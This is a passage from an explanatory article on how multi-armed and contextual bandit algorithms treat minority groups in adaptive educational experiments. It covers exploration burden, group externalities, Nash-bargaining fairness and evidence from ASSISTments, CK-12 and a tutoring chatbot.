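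Yet even in the first variant, the contextual bandit served the minority worse as the minority's share of the class shrank, so the easier comparison didn't make up for having fewer students. In separate simulations with 250 students and groups of equal size, the non-contextual bandit's rate of optimal assignments was higher by 5.4, 5.1, 5.3 and 5.7 percentage points in the four variants. Using an unnecessary characteristic therefore lowered the rate by about the same amount whatever the second group's success rates were.

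The same arithmetic applies if the groups swap success rates, so that the minority has the lower ones. In the first variant, the minority would have rates of 60% and 40% and would need about 29% more bad assignments than a majority of equal size. In the fourth, it would need about 45% fewer, but each would add twice as much regret. In both cases, the low baseline would somewhat increase the minority's regret, and its small size would increase it further.

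### Noise in continuous scores

For yes-or-no outcomes, the success rate determines the variance. Test scores and completion times are different, because two groups can have the same average and very different spreads. If scores follow a bell curve and the algorithm has to learn both the average and the spread, KL in the long-run bound is replaced by

½ ln(1 + gap² / *σ*²),

where *σ*² is the variance of scores under the worse condition. Honda and Takemura (2013), in *Optimality of Thompson Sampling for Gaussian Bandits Depends on Priors*, proved that Thompson sampling can achieve this bound, provided that its starting assumptions are cautious enough.

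Suppose the better hint raises test scores by 5 points in both groups, but the standard deviation is 10 points in the first group and 20 in the second. The formula gives 0.112 for the first group and 0.030 for the second, so the second needs about 3.7 times as many assignments to the worse hint. If the second group is also smaller, its students may still be split almost evenly between the two hints when the course ends.

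Early luck can be even more harmful when outcomes are scores. Rafferty and colleagues observed that a single extreme score can change the estimate for a condition so much that nearly all later students get the other one. In their simulations, a bandit detected a real difference in scores only 49% of the time with a sample large enough for uniform assignment to detect it 80% of the time. Doubling the sample raised the bandit's rate to 69%. Honda and Takemura found that two standard "non-informative" starting assumptions prevent Thompson sampling from reaching the bound. The algorithm usually performs well with them, but in rare cases its regret is very large.

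Scores can also vary more in one condition than in the other. For example, an intervention that mainly helps weaker students brings scores closer together. In *Adversarial bandits for drawing generalizable conclusions in non-adversarial experiments*, Yang, Zhang and Rafferty simulated 250 students and two conditions with average scores of 0 and 1. The standard deviation was 1 in one condition and up to 10 in the other, and they ran each setup 10,000 times. Thompson sampling gave students higher average scores than uniform assignment whichever condition was more variable. It made the difference between conditions easier to detect when the better condition was more variable, but harder to detect when the worse one was.

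A comparison is most precise when the noisier condition has more students, but a bandit sends more students to the better condition. Many educators hope for an intervention that raises the average and narrows the spread, and a bandit makes the benefit of such an intervention harder to confirm. Researchers usually don't know in advance which condition will be noisier.

Differences between groups also add noise. Suppose the standard deviation is 10 points within each group, and one group scores 20 points higher on average. If the groups are equally large, the standard deviation across all students is about 14 points. A non-contextual bandit has to find the better hint despite this extra variation, while a contextual one can account for it. Li and colleagues therefore caution that their findings for yes-or-no outcomes may not hold for scores. With scores, using group membership could help even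 if the same condition is best for every group.

### When students arrive

A baseline difference between groups can also mislead a bandit if the groups arrive at different times. For example, if students who wait until the deadline to do their homework are stronger than those who do it as soon as it is available, whichever condition the bandit favors by then will get most of the stronger students. That condition's success rate will rise even if it is no better than the others.

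Suppose two hints are equally good. The first 100 students succeed 40% of the time and the next 100 succeed 80% of the time. By chance, 60 of the first 100 get hint A. The bandit slightly prefers A by the time the stronger students arrive, and gives it to 90 of them:

| | Hint A | Hint B |
|---|---|---|
| Early students | 24 of 60 (40%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| Late students | 72 of 90 (80%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
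| Total | 96 of 150 (64%) | 24 of 50 (48%) |

Hints A and B perform equally well among early students and among late students, but A appears to be 16 percentage points better overall. This difference would still be statistically significant in a standard test. If the stronger students had come first and the assignments had been the same, A would have had a success rate of 56% and B 72%. In practice, the bandit would assign B to more students as A's success rate fell.

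Rafferty and colleagues tested this in simulations. They generated each student's outcome under both conditions, ranked students by the sum of the two outcomes and divided them into quarters. They varied how strongly the order of arrival depended on the quarter, from a random order to one in which the first student had a 46% chance of coming from the strongest quarter and a 10% chance of coming from the weakest, or the reverse. Sample sizes ranged from half to four times the number of students that uniform assignment would need to detect a medium-sized difference 80% of the time. They simulated each combination 500 times.

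When the conditions were equally good and stronger students tended to arrive later, the false positive rate reached 95%. The rate fell when stronger students tended to arrive earlier, because any condition that gained an early lead soon received weaker students and lost the lead. When one condition was better, the difference was harder to detect if stronger students tended to arrive earlier. It was easier to detect if they tended to arrive later, but only because the bandit underestimated the worse condition and so overestimated the difference.

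The order in which students arrived had almost no effect on their average reward. That is reassuring for the class as a whole, but the simulations didn't compare groups, and none included late students who needed a different condition from early ones. Rafferty and colleagues note that late students could need a different one, for instance if students who put off their homework spend less time on it and some hints take longer to read.

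Minority students who arrive late could also be under-served when both groups need the same condition. Suppose hint A works for 80% of the majority and 40% of the minority, while hint B works for 75% and 35%. Among the first 120 students, all from the majority, A has worked for 80 of 100 and B for 15 of 20, and the next student has about a one-in-four chance of getting B. The next 20 students all belong to the minority and all get A, which works for 8 of them. A's observed success rate drops to 73%, below B's 75%, and the chance of getting B rises to about one half. The bandit is now less likely to assign the better hint, just as minority students are arriving. If it tracked the two groups separately, the minority's low success rate would not lower A's rate relative to B's in this way.

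Baseline success rates can also vary for reasons other than differences between students. Zavaleta-Bernuy and colleagues warn that a test or an assignment deadline may have changed click rates in one of their batches of emails. In medicine, *Response adaptive designs for binary responses* (2017) distinguishes changes in the standard of care from *patient drift*, a change in who enrolls. Both can distort an adaptive trial. The educational equivalents would be a lecture that makes the homework easier for everyone and a change in the mix of students.

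Some methods try to separate the conditions' effects from such shifts. *Odds-Ratio Thompson Sampling* (2026) describes a website where 10% of weekday visitors buy something with one version and 12% with another. On weekends, when more people are just browsing, the rates fall to 5% and 6.1%, but the ratio of the odds stays the same. The method therefore re-estimates the baseline for each batch of visitors and carries over only its estimate of the odds ratio. This would remove the false difference in the example with two equally good hints. It would be less suitable if the late students needed a different hint, because the odds ratio would then change from batch to batch.

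*Adaptive Experimentation in the Presence of Exogenous Nonstationary Variation* (2022) presents a method that accounts for changing circumstances when learning from outcomes. The method assigns each condition with a probability equal to the chance that the condition is best for the whole population, regardless of who is arriving at the time. This keeps timing from distorting the comparison for a group that arrives late. But if that group is small and needs a different condition from the majority, the method would still tend to assign it the condition that suits the majority.

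## How one group's presence changes another's results

A majority can affect a minority's assignments even if every condition works equally well for both groups, because the majority's results help determine which conditions still need testing. Raghavan and colleagues study this effect by letting the groups differ only in which conditions they can use. The same assignment rule is then best for everyone, so any harm to the minority must come from the learning process.

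They call the effect a *group externality*, after the economists' term for a side effect on other people. For a given algorithm,

group externality = *R*(minority alone) − *R*(minority with the majority present).

If the minority would lose three completed homeworks in an experiment on its own but loses five with the majority present, the externality is −2. A positive value means the majority's presence reduces the minority's loss.

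### The two-bridge example

Raghavan and colleagues use the example of a navigation app that sends drivers over one of two bridges. The majority, 95% of drivers, can reach only the top bridge. Of the minority, 95% can reach only the bottom bridge and 5% can reach both. With 10,000 drivers, that gives:

| Starting point | Group | Drivers | Bridges available |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Majority | 9,500 | Top |
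| C | Minority | 475 | Bottom |
| B | Minority | 25 | Both |

Only the 25 drivers from B have a choice, so they incur all the regret. Suppose the reward is 1 for arriving on time, which happens 50% of the time on the better bridge. The other bridge's rate is lower by 1/√*T*, where *T* is the number of drivers, so the gap is one percentage point for 10,000 drivers. Because the gap shrinks as the number of drivers grows, having more drivers doesn't make the better bridge easier to identify.

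The app uses LinUCB. Like UCB, it is an *optimistic* algorithm, which favors options with few results. In this example, it adds a bonus of *f*/√*N* to a bridge's average result, where *N* is the number of drivers who have used the bridge. The proof requires *f* to be at least 2√(ln *T*) for *T* drivers, or about 6.1 for 10,000 drivers.

By the end, about 9,500 drivers have used the top bridge and about 475 have used the bottom one, so the bonuses are 0.06 and 0.28. The algorithm would choose the top bridge only if its observed success rate were 22 percentage points higher. It therefore sends drivers from B over the bottom bridge, whichever bridge is better.

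Without the majority, only drivers from B ever use the top bridge. Its bonus is at least 1.2, because at most 25 drivers have used it, while the bottom bridge's bonus is still about 0.28. The algorithm now sends drivers from B over the top bridge. The minority's regret depends on which bridge happens to be better:

| | Minority alone | With the majority | The majority's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
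| Top bridge is better | Constant | Order √*T* | Harmful |
| Bottom bridge is better | Order √*T* | Constant | Helpful |

"Constant" means that the expected loss stays below a fixed amount however many drivers there are. "Order √*T*" means that a hundred times as many drivers lose about ten times as much in total. But the amounts are small. If all 25 drivers from B took the worse bridge, the expected loss would be a quarter of one on-time arrival. With a million drivers in total, the loss would be 2.5 on-time arrivals.

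### Why no algorithm gets the best of both

In each row of the table, LinUCB has constant regret either with the majority or without it. Raghavan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always match the better of these two results. No algorithm can even guarantee to stay within a factor of that result that grows more slowly than √*T*.

In the proof, a coin flip decides which bridge is better. The bridges' success rates differ by only 1/√*T*, where *T* is the number of drivers, so each driver's result provides very little evidence about the coin. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures this evidence, is at most 3.5/*T* per driver, so the total is at most 3.5 however many drivers there are. An algorithm therefore always has some chance of sending at least half the drivers from B over the wrong bridge.

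The two probabilities of such an error, one for each outcome of the coin flip, must add up to at least about 1.5%. This minimum is small, but it stays fixed while the loss from an error grows with √*T*, so the expected loss also grows with √*T*. Ignoring the majority's data doesn't help, since the result covers algorithms that do so.

### When a greedy algorithm removes the harm

A greedy algorithm, which never explores, can get stuck with a worse option after unlucky results. But Raghavan and colleagues prove that it nearly eliminates the majority's harm to the minority if the data are diverse enough.

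The model describes each option with a list of *d* numbers. For a hint, these might be its length, reading level and the number of steps it shows. The expected reward is a weighted sum of these numbers, with the same unknown weights for all options and both groups. Under the diversity condition, every number for every option varies randomly and independently from one user to the next, following a bell curve with standard deviation *ρ*.

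The algorithm updates its estimates after every *Y* users. The minority's expected regret, averaged over the possible values of the weights, is then at most

*Y* × *R*ₘᵢₙ + a term of order √*d*/*ρ*² (ignoring logarithmic factors).

For any other algorithm, *R*ₘᵢₙ is the minority's regret with or without the majority, whichever is smaller. *Y* needs to grow only slowly with the number of users, but it must be larger when *ρ* is small. The greedy algorithm therefore keeps the minority's regret close to the smaller of these two values, which is impossible in the two-bridge example.

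The random variation serves as exploration. Suppose two hints are alike except that one shows two steps and the other shows four. The average of their results estimates how well a three-step hint would work, even if no student has seen one. With enough variation, the algorithm can estimate the reward for any option this way. By contrast, a result from the top bridge can't be used to estimate the reward for the bottom one.

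Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, work out exactly when a greedy algorithm can fail if the model has a finite number of possible reward functions. It can fail if there is a *decoy*, a false account of the rewards that makes a wrong assignment rule look best and predicts the same average rewards under that rule as the true account. Following the rule then never produces evidence against the decoy. In the linear model, no decoy exists if each option's description varies in every direction across the features the model weights, independently of the other options. If longer hints always used easier words, for example, the algorithm might be unable to separate the effects of length and word difficulty.

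Most educational experiments don't meet this condition. They compare a few fixed hints, and a yes-or-no characteristic such as group membership can't vary by small random amounts. Many contextual bandits also have separate weights for each hint, so results for one hint give little information about another. According to *A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm for the Linear Contextual Bandit* (2018), the greedy algorithm with separate weights needs a few initial results for every option, even with random variation. A burn-in period could supply these results.

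The variation also helps less if it changes all the options together. Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues (2020) prove in *Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* that the greedy algorithm's overall regret still nearly matches that of any other algorithm in this case. But if the variation is identical for every option, no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than √*T*. If the variation is independent, regret grows at most roughly with the cube root of *T*.

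### Who does the exploring

A group that can see another group's results may need to explore very little. *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding* (Jung, Kannan and Lutz, 2018) compares someone who learns alone with a *free rider*, who also sees another person's choices and results. The lone learner's regret grows logarithmically, but the free rider's can stay constant if the other person tries every option often enough, as standard algorithms do.

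Baek and Farias ask which group ends up exploring for the others. Their simplest example has two groups and three conditions. Here it is as an invented educational case, with the average rewards from their simulation:

| Hint | Who can use it | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Everyone | 0 |
| Audio description | Group A (students who use screen readers) | 0.5 |
| Interactive diagram | Group B (all other students) | 0.7 |

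Scores have a standard deviation of 1. The effects of the audio description and the diagram are already known, but the algorithm has to test whether the text hint is better. Giving a student the text hint lowers the student's score by an average of 0.5 points in group A and 0.7 points in group B.

Group A also needs more evidence. By the long-run bound of Lai and Robbins, the algorithm must test the text hint about 2 ln *T*/gap² times, which is 8 ln *T* for group A and 4.1 ln *T* for group B. Group A's 8 ln *T* results are more than enough for group B too, so the class as a whole loses the fewest points when group A does all the testing. Group A then loses 0.5 × 8 ln *T* = 4 ln *T* points, the same as it would have lost alone, while group B loses almost nothing.

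Baek and Farias prove that if one group's best available condition is worse than every other group's, any algorithm that minimizes total regret in the long run leaves that group no better off than if the experiment had included only that group. This holds whatever the groups' sizes, so the group that gains nothing could be a small minority.

An algorithm can produce this outcome without using group membership as a reason to explore. KL-UCB, the optimistic algorithm in the proof, computes an upper bound on each condition's plausible average reward. The bound for the text hint rises slowly while no student gets it. When it passes 0.5, the next student in group A gets the text hint, and the new result lowers the bound, so it rarely reaches the 0.7 needed for a student in group B to get the hint. In simulations with 3,000 users, half from each group, group B's regret almost stopped growing after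 about 200 users.

In an ordinary course, the testing may never end for group A. Suppose 25 of 250 students use screen readers and arrive at regular intervals. Suppose also that the *t*-th student's assignment uses a simpler bonus of √(2 ln *t*/*N*) and that results match the true averages. All 25 students in group A would get the text hint, compared with about 12 of the 225 in group B. Group A's students would also all have got it if they had been alone in the course, so their classmates' results don't help them. Uniform assignment between the two hints available to them would have given it to only about half.

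The conflict disappears if the text hint is the best one for group A but not for group B. Students in group A then get the hint that helps them most, and group B learns from their results.

### Sharing the burden by bargaining

To divide the exploration more fairly, Baek and Farias use a theory of bargaining that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950. It treats the groups as parties who can either pool their data or learn alone. If *u*(*g*) is the regret that pooling saves a group, the *Nash bargaining solution* maximizes

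Σ ln *u*(*g*), summed over the groups,

which is the same as maximizing the product of the gains. If any group gains nothing, the product is zero, so minimizing total regret can give the worst possible score.

Nash proved that this is the only solution that meets four requirements. No alternative may make one party better off without making another worse off. Parties in identical positions must gain equally. The outcome must not depend on the units or starting point of anyone's scale. Removing alternatives that the parties would have rejected must not change the outcome.

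In the three-hint example, the long-run formulas give these regrets, as multiples of ln *T*:

| Arrangement | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each group learns alone | 4.00 | 2.86 | 6.86 |
| Lowest total regret | 4.00 | 0 | 4.00 |
| Nash bargaining solution | 2.98 | 1.43 | 4.41 |

Under the Nash solution, group B does about 26% of the testing. If it did one percentage point more, group A's gain would rise by 3.9% and group B's would fall by 3.9%. Any small shift in testing from this solution raises one group's gain by the same percentage that it lowers the other's.

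The *price of fairness* is the share of the total possible gain that the groups give up. Pooling could save 2.86 in total and the Nash solution saves 2.45, so the price of fairness is 14%. In the simulation with 3,000 users, it was 6.5%, and total regret was 4.7% higher than under KL-UCB.

The price of fairness depends heavily on which groups can use which conditions. Baek and Farias generated random problems with 3 to 50 groups and ten conditions, each available to a given group with probability one half. The median was between 1.5% and 7.3%. In problems they designed to make it high, the median was between 33% and 52%.

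Their algorithm PF-UCB (for "proportionally fair") works toward the Nash solution without knowing the average rewards in advance. For each new student, it takes these steps:

1. Estimate the average rewards from the results so far, and calculate what share of each condition's tests each group should do.
2. List every condition that has the highest upper bound for at least one group.
3. If the student can use a condition on the list, and her group has done no more than its share of that condition's tests, assign it.
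4. Otherwise, assign the available condition with the best average so far.

Baek and Farias prove that PF-UCB reaches the Nash solution in the long run, but a course may end before the estimates in the first step become reliable. Blanchard and Goyal show that, over a finite horizon, pooling divides each group's worst-case regret by about the square root of the number of groups (1.4 for two groups) if all groups can use the same conditions, and doesn't help if they have no conditions in common. But their groups all choose equally often, so the results don't apply to a minority that supplies less data than the majority.

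### The warfarin calculations

Baek and Farias also applied the bargaining approach to the warfarin records, where minimizing total regret had helped one racial group much less than the others. The algorithm chooses a low, medium or high dose for each patient, and the reward is 1 if the patient's correct dose is in that range. To calculate long-run regrets, they fitted a linear model to the records and treated it as the truth, so the results don't come from running the algorithms on patients. The table shows each group's gain relative to learning alone (again as a multiple of ln *T*):

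| Patients | Gain with lowest total regret | Gain with the Nash solution |
|---|---|---|
| Race A | 23.7 | 25.6 |
| Race B | 69.2 | 49.4 |
| Race C | 7.6 | 24.6 |
| All races | 100.4 | 99.6 |
| Under 70 | 13.1 | 15.4 |
| 70 or older | 54.9 | 48.7 |
| Both age groups | 68.0 | 64.1 |

The Nash solution more than tripled group C's gain and reduced the total gain by less than 1%. Most of group C's improvement came from a smaller gain for group B, which still gained the most. The change was smaller for the age groups, and the total gain fell by more, about 6%. Patients under 70 gained little from pooling under either arrangement, compared with the 165 they would have lost alone.

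### Does the two-bridge harm matter in a course?

Baek and Farias object that the harm in the two-bridge example depends on a fixed horizon. The gap between the bridges' success rates is 1/√*T*, so it shrinks as the number of drivers, *T*, grows. If the success rates stay fixed instead, the majority can only help the minority in the long run. Drivers from A and C have no choice of bridge, so they keep testing both bridges without adding regret. Without the majority, the app has to test the top bridge on drivers from B, and their regret grows with the logarithm of *T* if that bridge is worse.

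This is correct, but a course has a fixed horizon and no long run. Any harm that grows more slowly than the logarithm of *T* counts as zero in Baek and Farias's measure, and that can include all the harm to the first few hundred students.

In a hypothetical class of 250 students, a hint comes in English and Spanish versions. The majority are 200 students who read only English. The minority are 40 students who read only Spanish and 10 who read both languages. The English version works for 60% of the students who can read it, and the Spanish version works for 40% of those who can read it.

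Using LinUCB's formula from the two-bridge example, the English version's bonus is 0.33 at the end of the course and the Spanish version's is 0.66. This 33-point difference exceeds the English version's true advantage of 20 points for bilingual students, and it is even larger earlier in the course. The bilingual students would therefore usually get the Spanish version throughout, and about 4 of the 10 would succeed. Without the majority, few students would have tried the English version, so the bilingual students would get it and about 6 would succeed.

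The bilingual students thus have about two fewer successes when the majority is present, even though the gap is large. If the Spanish version were the better one, the majority's presence would help them by the same amount. With the same mix of students, the course would need about 850 students before the difference in bonuses fell below 20 points. For a gap of 10 points, it would need about 4,200, so the long-run argument offers little reassurance here.

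A smaller bonus would reduce the harm, and Thompson sampling has no bonus. Suppose that halfway through the course, the English version has worked for 60 of 100 students and the Spanish version for 8 of 20. Thompson sampling would then give the next bilingual student the English version with about 95% probability. The majority's results help here because they provide good evidence about a version that few minority students can use. Since most of the educational experiments described so far use Thompson sampling, the two-bridge harm is mainly a concern for courses that use an optimistic algorithm.

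With the original shares, even that concern would be negligible. Only one driver in 400 has a choice, so a class of 250 would usually contain at most one such student.

### When students have different options

The two-bridge and three-hint examples apply to courses where some students can't use every condition. Besides language barriers and incompatibility with screen readers, the reason might be a video without captions or a simulation that doesn't run on a school's tablets. Students with only one option provide evidence about it without any exploration, and the algorithm can explore only with students who have a choice.

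Both examples also assume that a condition works equally well for everyone who can use it. That is doubtful for language versions, because a bilingual student may find the Spanish version harder than a student who grew up reading Spanish would. Pooling their results could then make the wrong version look better, as it can for any two groups with different needs.

In most educational experiments, every student can get every condition, but how well each condition works differs between groups. The two-bridge example doesn't cover this case. If each condition also worked equally well for every group, the groups would be interchangeable, and exploring on one would worsen outcomes no more than exploring on another. Baek and Farias's linear model does cover this case, as in the warfarin calculations, where every patient could get every dose. But they prove the result about the most disadvantaged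 group only for the simpler model. In the linear model, one has to calculate separately for each case which group bears the burden of exploration.

Even when the exploration is divided fairly, access remains unequal. If the interactive diagram works better than the audio description, students who use screen readers will do worse even when all the success rates are known. Baek and Farias therefore treat this as a separate fairness problem. An accessible diagram would address it directly and remove the reason for testing the text hint mainly on those students.

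## What data from real students show

Most of the results so far come from theory or from simulations in which researchers set the success rates themselves, so they do not show how students really respond. Resampling and live experiments use data from real students. In *resampling*, a computer runs the bandit on the records of a finished experiment and draws each outcome from students who received the condition the bandit picks. In a live experiment, the bandit assigns conditions to students while they are learning. Researchers can resample an experiment a thousand times, but any chance patterns in the original data affect every repetition. A live experiment usually runs once, often with few members of any small group.

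### Replaying two homework experiments

Li and colleagues resampled data from two ASSISTments experiments, one with 320 students and one with 129. In each, the control and experimental conditions differed mainly in what students saw after a wrong answer, such as the type of hint. Students finished the homework once they answered three problems in a row correctly.

The contextual bandit used one student characteristic, the percentage of earlier ASSISTments problems answered correctly. The researchers sorted students into quarters by this percentage. In the larger experiment, the quarters were unequal because students who made no mistakes never entered it. They contained 113, 100, 69 and 38 students, from the lowest percentages to the highest. In the smaller experiment, each quarter had 28 to 34 students.

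The outcomes were finishing the homework, which most students did, and finishing it *quickly*, meaning in no more problems than the median finisher needed.

Each run had as many students as the original experiment. At every step, the program picked a student at random and the bandit chose a condition. The program then drew an outcome from the real students in the same quarter who had received that condition. The researchers did this 1,000 times for each experiment and outcome, and both kinds of bandit faced the same sequence of students. The table shows how the contextual bandit's optimal-assignment rate compared with that of the non-contextual one:

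| Experiment and outcome | Lowest quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Highest quarter | All students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 320 students, finished | Lower | Lower | Lower | Much higher | 1 point lower |
| 320 students, finished quickly | Higher | Higher | Higher | Higher | Higher |
| 129 students, finished | Higher | Similar | Similar | No difference possible | Slightly higher |
| 129 students, finished quickly | Much higher | Higher | Higher | Slightly lower | Higher |

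Using the characteristic helped at least one quarter in every case and raised the overall rate in three cases out of four. The effect on rewards was modest. The two bandits' average rewards never differed by more than 0.075, and the contextual bandit came within 12% of the best achievable reward for every quarter.

Li and colleagues picked the two experiments because the better condition seemed to depend on the quarter, which is the situation where a contextual bandit can help most. The results therefore don't show how often personalization helps.

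### When the smallest group is the strongest

The first row of the table is a split-best scenario with a small minority. The condition that helped more students finish on average was worse for the 38 students in the highest quarter (11.9% of the class), so the non-contextual bandit tended to give them the wrong condition.

The contextual bandit raised the average reward of the 38 students in the minority group by about 0.044, or 1.7 finished homeworks per run. The other 282 students lost a little, because the algorithm had to explore separately in each quarter before settling on the condition that the non-contextual bandit already favored. The average for all 320 students fell by less than 0.005, or fewer than 1.6 homeworks. The 282 students must therefore have lost between 1.7 and 3.3 homeworks in total, at most about one for every 85 students.

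The non-contextual bandit led to slightly more finished homeworks in total than the contextual bandit, but clearly worse results for the smallest group. That group consisted of the students with the best record. The contextual bandit improved their results, but other students, including those with the worst record, did less well under it. A school that cares mainly about low achievers could reasonably prefer the non-contextual bandit, even though it under-served the minority here.

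In the 129-student experiment, the lowest quarter of students did best in a different condition from the class as a whole. That quarter had 33 students, about as many as each of the others, but the other three together outweighed it. The contextual bandit helped the weakest students most and also raised the class average. Using the same student characteristic to assign conditions can favor strong students in one homework assignment and weak students in another.

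These patterns may not be reliable because the groups were so small. If the 38 students in the highest quarter split evenly, about 19 received each condition. With finishing rates of 80% to 85%, the difference between the conditions has a standard error of about 12 percentage points. Even if the condition that was better for the rest of the class was really 5 points better for the highest quarter too, the other condition would have the higher finishing rate in that quarter about one time in three.

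Splitting students into four groups makes such reversals more likely. If two conditions were equally good for everyone, the one with the higher observed success rate would still differ between groups by chance in seven out of eight experiments. Repeating the resampling 1,000 times doesn't help, because every run treats the observed success rates as the true ones. *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* makes this objection to the study, warning that resampling can increase the risk of false discoveries.

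The averages also don't show how much results varied between runs. For some quarters, the contextual bandit's runs fell into two clusters, one with high optimal-assignment rates and one with much lower rates. A real class would get only one run, so its result could fall in either cluster.

### When knowing the quarter helps everyone

In the 320-student experiment, using the quarter improved assignments for every group when the outcome was finishing quickly, even though an extra characteristic slows learning. It helped because the two conditions had very different success rates within every quarter except the second, but these differences nearly canceled out in the class as a whole.

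The table below uses the real group sizes and invented gaps that follow this pattern. A plus sign means the experimental condition is better. The last column gives the rule-of-thumb estimate of how long a bandit's assignments stay nearly even.

| Quarter | Students | Difference between conditions | Students needed to tell the conditions apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 113 | +20 points | 25 |
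| Second | 100 | +3 points | 1,100 |
| Third | 69 | −20 points | 25 |
| Highest | 38 | −20 points | 25 |
| All students | 320 | +1.3 points | 5,800 |

The non-contextual bandit has to detect a difference of 1.3 points, which is far too small to detect reliably with 320 students. It stays near an even split or shifts toward whichever condition happens to do better early on, so on average about half the students in each quarter get the better condition for their quarter. The contextual bandit makes four comparisons with less data for each, but three of the differences are easy to detect. Even the highest quarter, with only 38 students, has enough for the algorithm to start favoring the better condition.

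The largest group also benefits, because the other groups' results no longer mask its preference. The second quarter has little preference to detect, and Li and colleagues saw the lowest rate of optimal assignment there.

### How often the best condition differs

The CK-12 study is much larger, and its questions were not chosen because they showed signs that students needed different help. From August 2022 to May 2023, the CK-12 system gave randomly chosen help to about a million students in six online science courses. After a wrong answer, a student might see a hint, a paragraph from the lesson or definitions of key terms, or just get another try. The system handled more than 23.8 million requests for help. After excluding questions with too little data, the researchers estimated the effects of about 43,000 of these options, which they call assistance actions.

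The choice of help clearly mattered. The options differed significantly in their effect on the second attempt for 70.5% of questions. For longer-term outcomes, such as completing the practice session, the figure was about 11%. One biology question about membrane proteins gave these results:

| Help after a wrong answer | Students | Correct on second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraph from the lesson | 940 | 77.4% |
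| Hint about the prefix "mono-" | 986 | 69.3% |
| No help | 872 | 31.3% |
| Definitions of key terms | 936 | 25.9% |
| Hint about the word "integral" | 940 | 25.5% |

The example also suggests why a personalized policy rarely beats a single policy for everyone. The paragraph leads the definitions by more than 50 points, so its benefit could vary by 20 or 30 points between groups and it would still be far ahead in all of them. A modest variation could reverse only the order of the paragraph and the "mono-" hint, which are 8 points apart. But the gain from giving the hint to a group that did slightly better with it would be small and hard to detect.

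Some of the variation the researchers did find may have little to do with students' needs. The characteristic most often linked to a varying effect was the question's position in the practice session. It mattered in 10.3% of cases when the outcome was the student's estimated ability at the end. The researchers think this is probably because help given late in a session has fewer remaining answers to influence.

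Personalized rules significantly outperformed the best single option in only four of the thousands of cases. The rules came from a causal forest, a method that sorts people by how much they seem to benefit from a treatment. For characteristics like ability and past use of the system, the split-best scenario therefore seems uncommon, or at least its effects are usually small.

This doesn't settle the question for small groups, because the study did not examine any specifically, and the student characteristics it considered did not include language, disability or ethnicity. Students who use screen readers or are still learning English could have needed different help without this showing up in the results.

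Even if the data had identified such groups, their small size would have made differences between options hard to detect. The question about membrane proteins had more than 850 results for every option, so a group making up 10% of students would have had about 90 results per option. A comparison of two options with 90 students each can reliably detect only differences of about 20 percentage points or more. Correcting for thousands of tests would raise that threshold further.

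The researchers also compared their single best policy with randomly chosen help in more than 166,000 live practice sessions. The share of sessions in which students reached the target of ten correct answers rose from 67.6% to 71.2% in biology and from 47.5% to 48.6% in physics. The researchers fixed this policy beforehand, so it did not adapt as new students arrived. They reported the results by course, so a small group could have done worse while the average rose.

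### A live test of personalized videos

Prihar and colleagues tested a contextual bandit on ASSISTments with an algorithm that they designed for both teaching and research. It belongs to the *epsilon-greedy* family. With probability *ε* it chooses a condition at random, and otherwise it chooses the one with the highest predicted reward. Many such algorithms keep *ε* fixed, which wastes assignments once the predictions are good. Theirs, called Dynamic Linear Epsilon-Greedy, works as follows:

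1. Make a number of random choices to collect initial data.
2. Fit a linear model that predicts the reward from characteristics of the student, the problem and the content.
3. For each new student, choose at random with probability *ε*, and otherwise choose the option with the highest prediction.
4. Update the model only after random choices, but record the prediction error after every choice.
5. Reset *ε* to 1 − √(*E*ᵣ/*E*ₚ), where *E*ᵣ is the mean squared error for random choices and *E*ₚ is the mean squared error for choices that followed the predictions.

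At first, the model fits the few random choices closely and predicts the others badly, so *ε* is high. As the fitting and prediction errors converge, *ε* approaches zero. Researchers can analyze the random choices much as they would analyze data from an ordinary randomized experiment.

The rule can work poorly for small groups because both errors are averages over all students. Suppose the two errors are equal for 95% of students, but for the remaining 5% the squared error is 50% higher when the algorithm follows its predictions. The formula then gives an *ε* of about 1%. The algorithm would almost stop exploring while its predictions for the small group were still poor, and it would rarely collect the data needed to improve them.

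In the live test, from October to December 2022, students who were stuck could ask for a video about the skill they were practicing. ASSISTments had five videos for each skill. For each request, the system picked a video using either the bandit or random choice, with equal probability. The bandit made 2,982 recommendations and random choice made 3,053. The reward was 1 if the student then solved the next problem without help.

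The two methods did not differ significantly in the live test. In an earlier resampled test with a million recommendations, the same bandit algorithm had significantly outperformed random choice. The live test had far less data, spread over 217 skills, and the bandit showed each video only about 5.5 times on average. The videos may also have been about equally good.

The researchers then compared students with above-average and below-average earlier scores. Five features of the videos appeared to suit one group and not the other. For example, stronger students seemed to do better with longer videos and videos that showed a face, while weaker students seemed to do better with shorter videos and videos without a face. These are correlations, since the videos differed in many ways at once.

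The statistical evidence for them is also weaker than it looks. The analysis used only the bandit's random choices, roughly 600 recommendations. The researchers refitted their model 10,000 times to resampled data and ran a t-test on the results. With that many refits, the test can give an extremely significant result even when there are few students. The study didn't report whether the bandit served either group better than random choice did.

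### A chatbot that adjusts its pace

Cai, Grossman and colleagues (2021), in *Bandit algorithms to personalize educational chatbots*, ran a live test with adults recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. A chatbot called MathBot taught them about arithmetic sequences. Before each assessment question, the chatbot could show or skip an explanation and add or leave out a practice problem, which gave four conditions. For about half the participants, a contextual form of Thompson sampling chose the condition using their score on a quiz taken before the lesson. For the others, the choice was random.

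The bandit's participants finished about two and a half minutes (12%) sooner than those under random choice and did equally well on the final quiz. They were also less likely to drop out (9% compared with 15%).

Like the CK-12 study, this one gives little support to personalization itself. The researchers fitted three models to the data from the randomly assigned participants. The most successful model did not use the participants' scores and chose one best condition for each question. The researchers did not report how the bandit affected people with low or high starting scores.

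Such a breakdown would have been useful because of how the study defined the reward. A correct first answer earned 150 points, and each second spent on the lesson subtracted one point. A 60-second explanation therefore increases the reward only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 40 percentage points. If it raised low scorers' chance by 30 points, the algorithm would learn to skip it for them. The optimal-assignment rate would count this as their best condition even though they would be learning less, so it can't reveal this kind of harm.

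### Low scorers and learned tutoring policies

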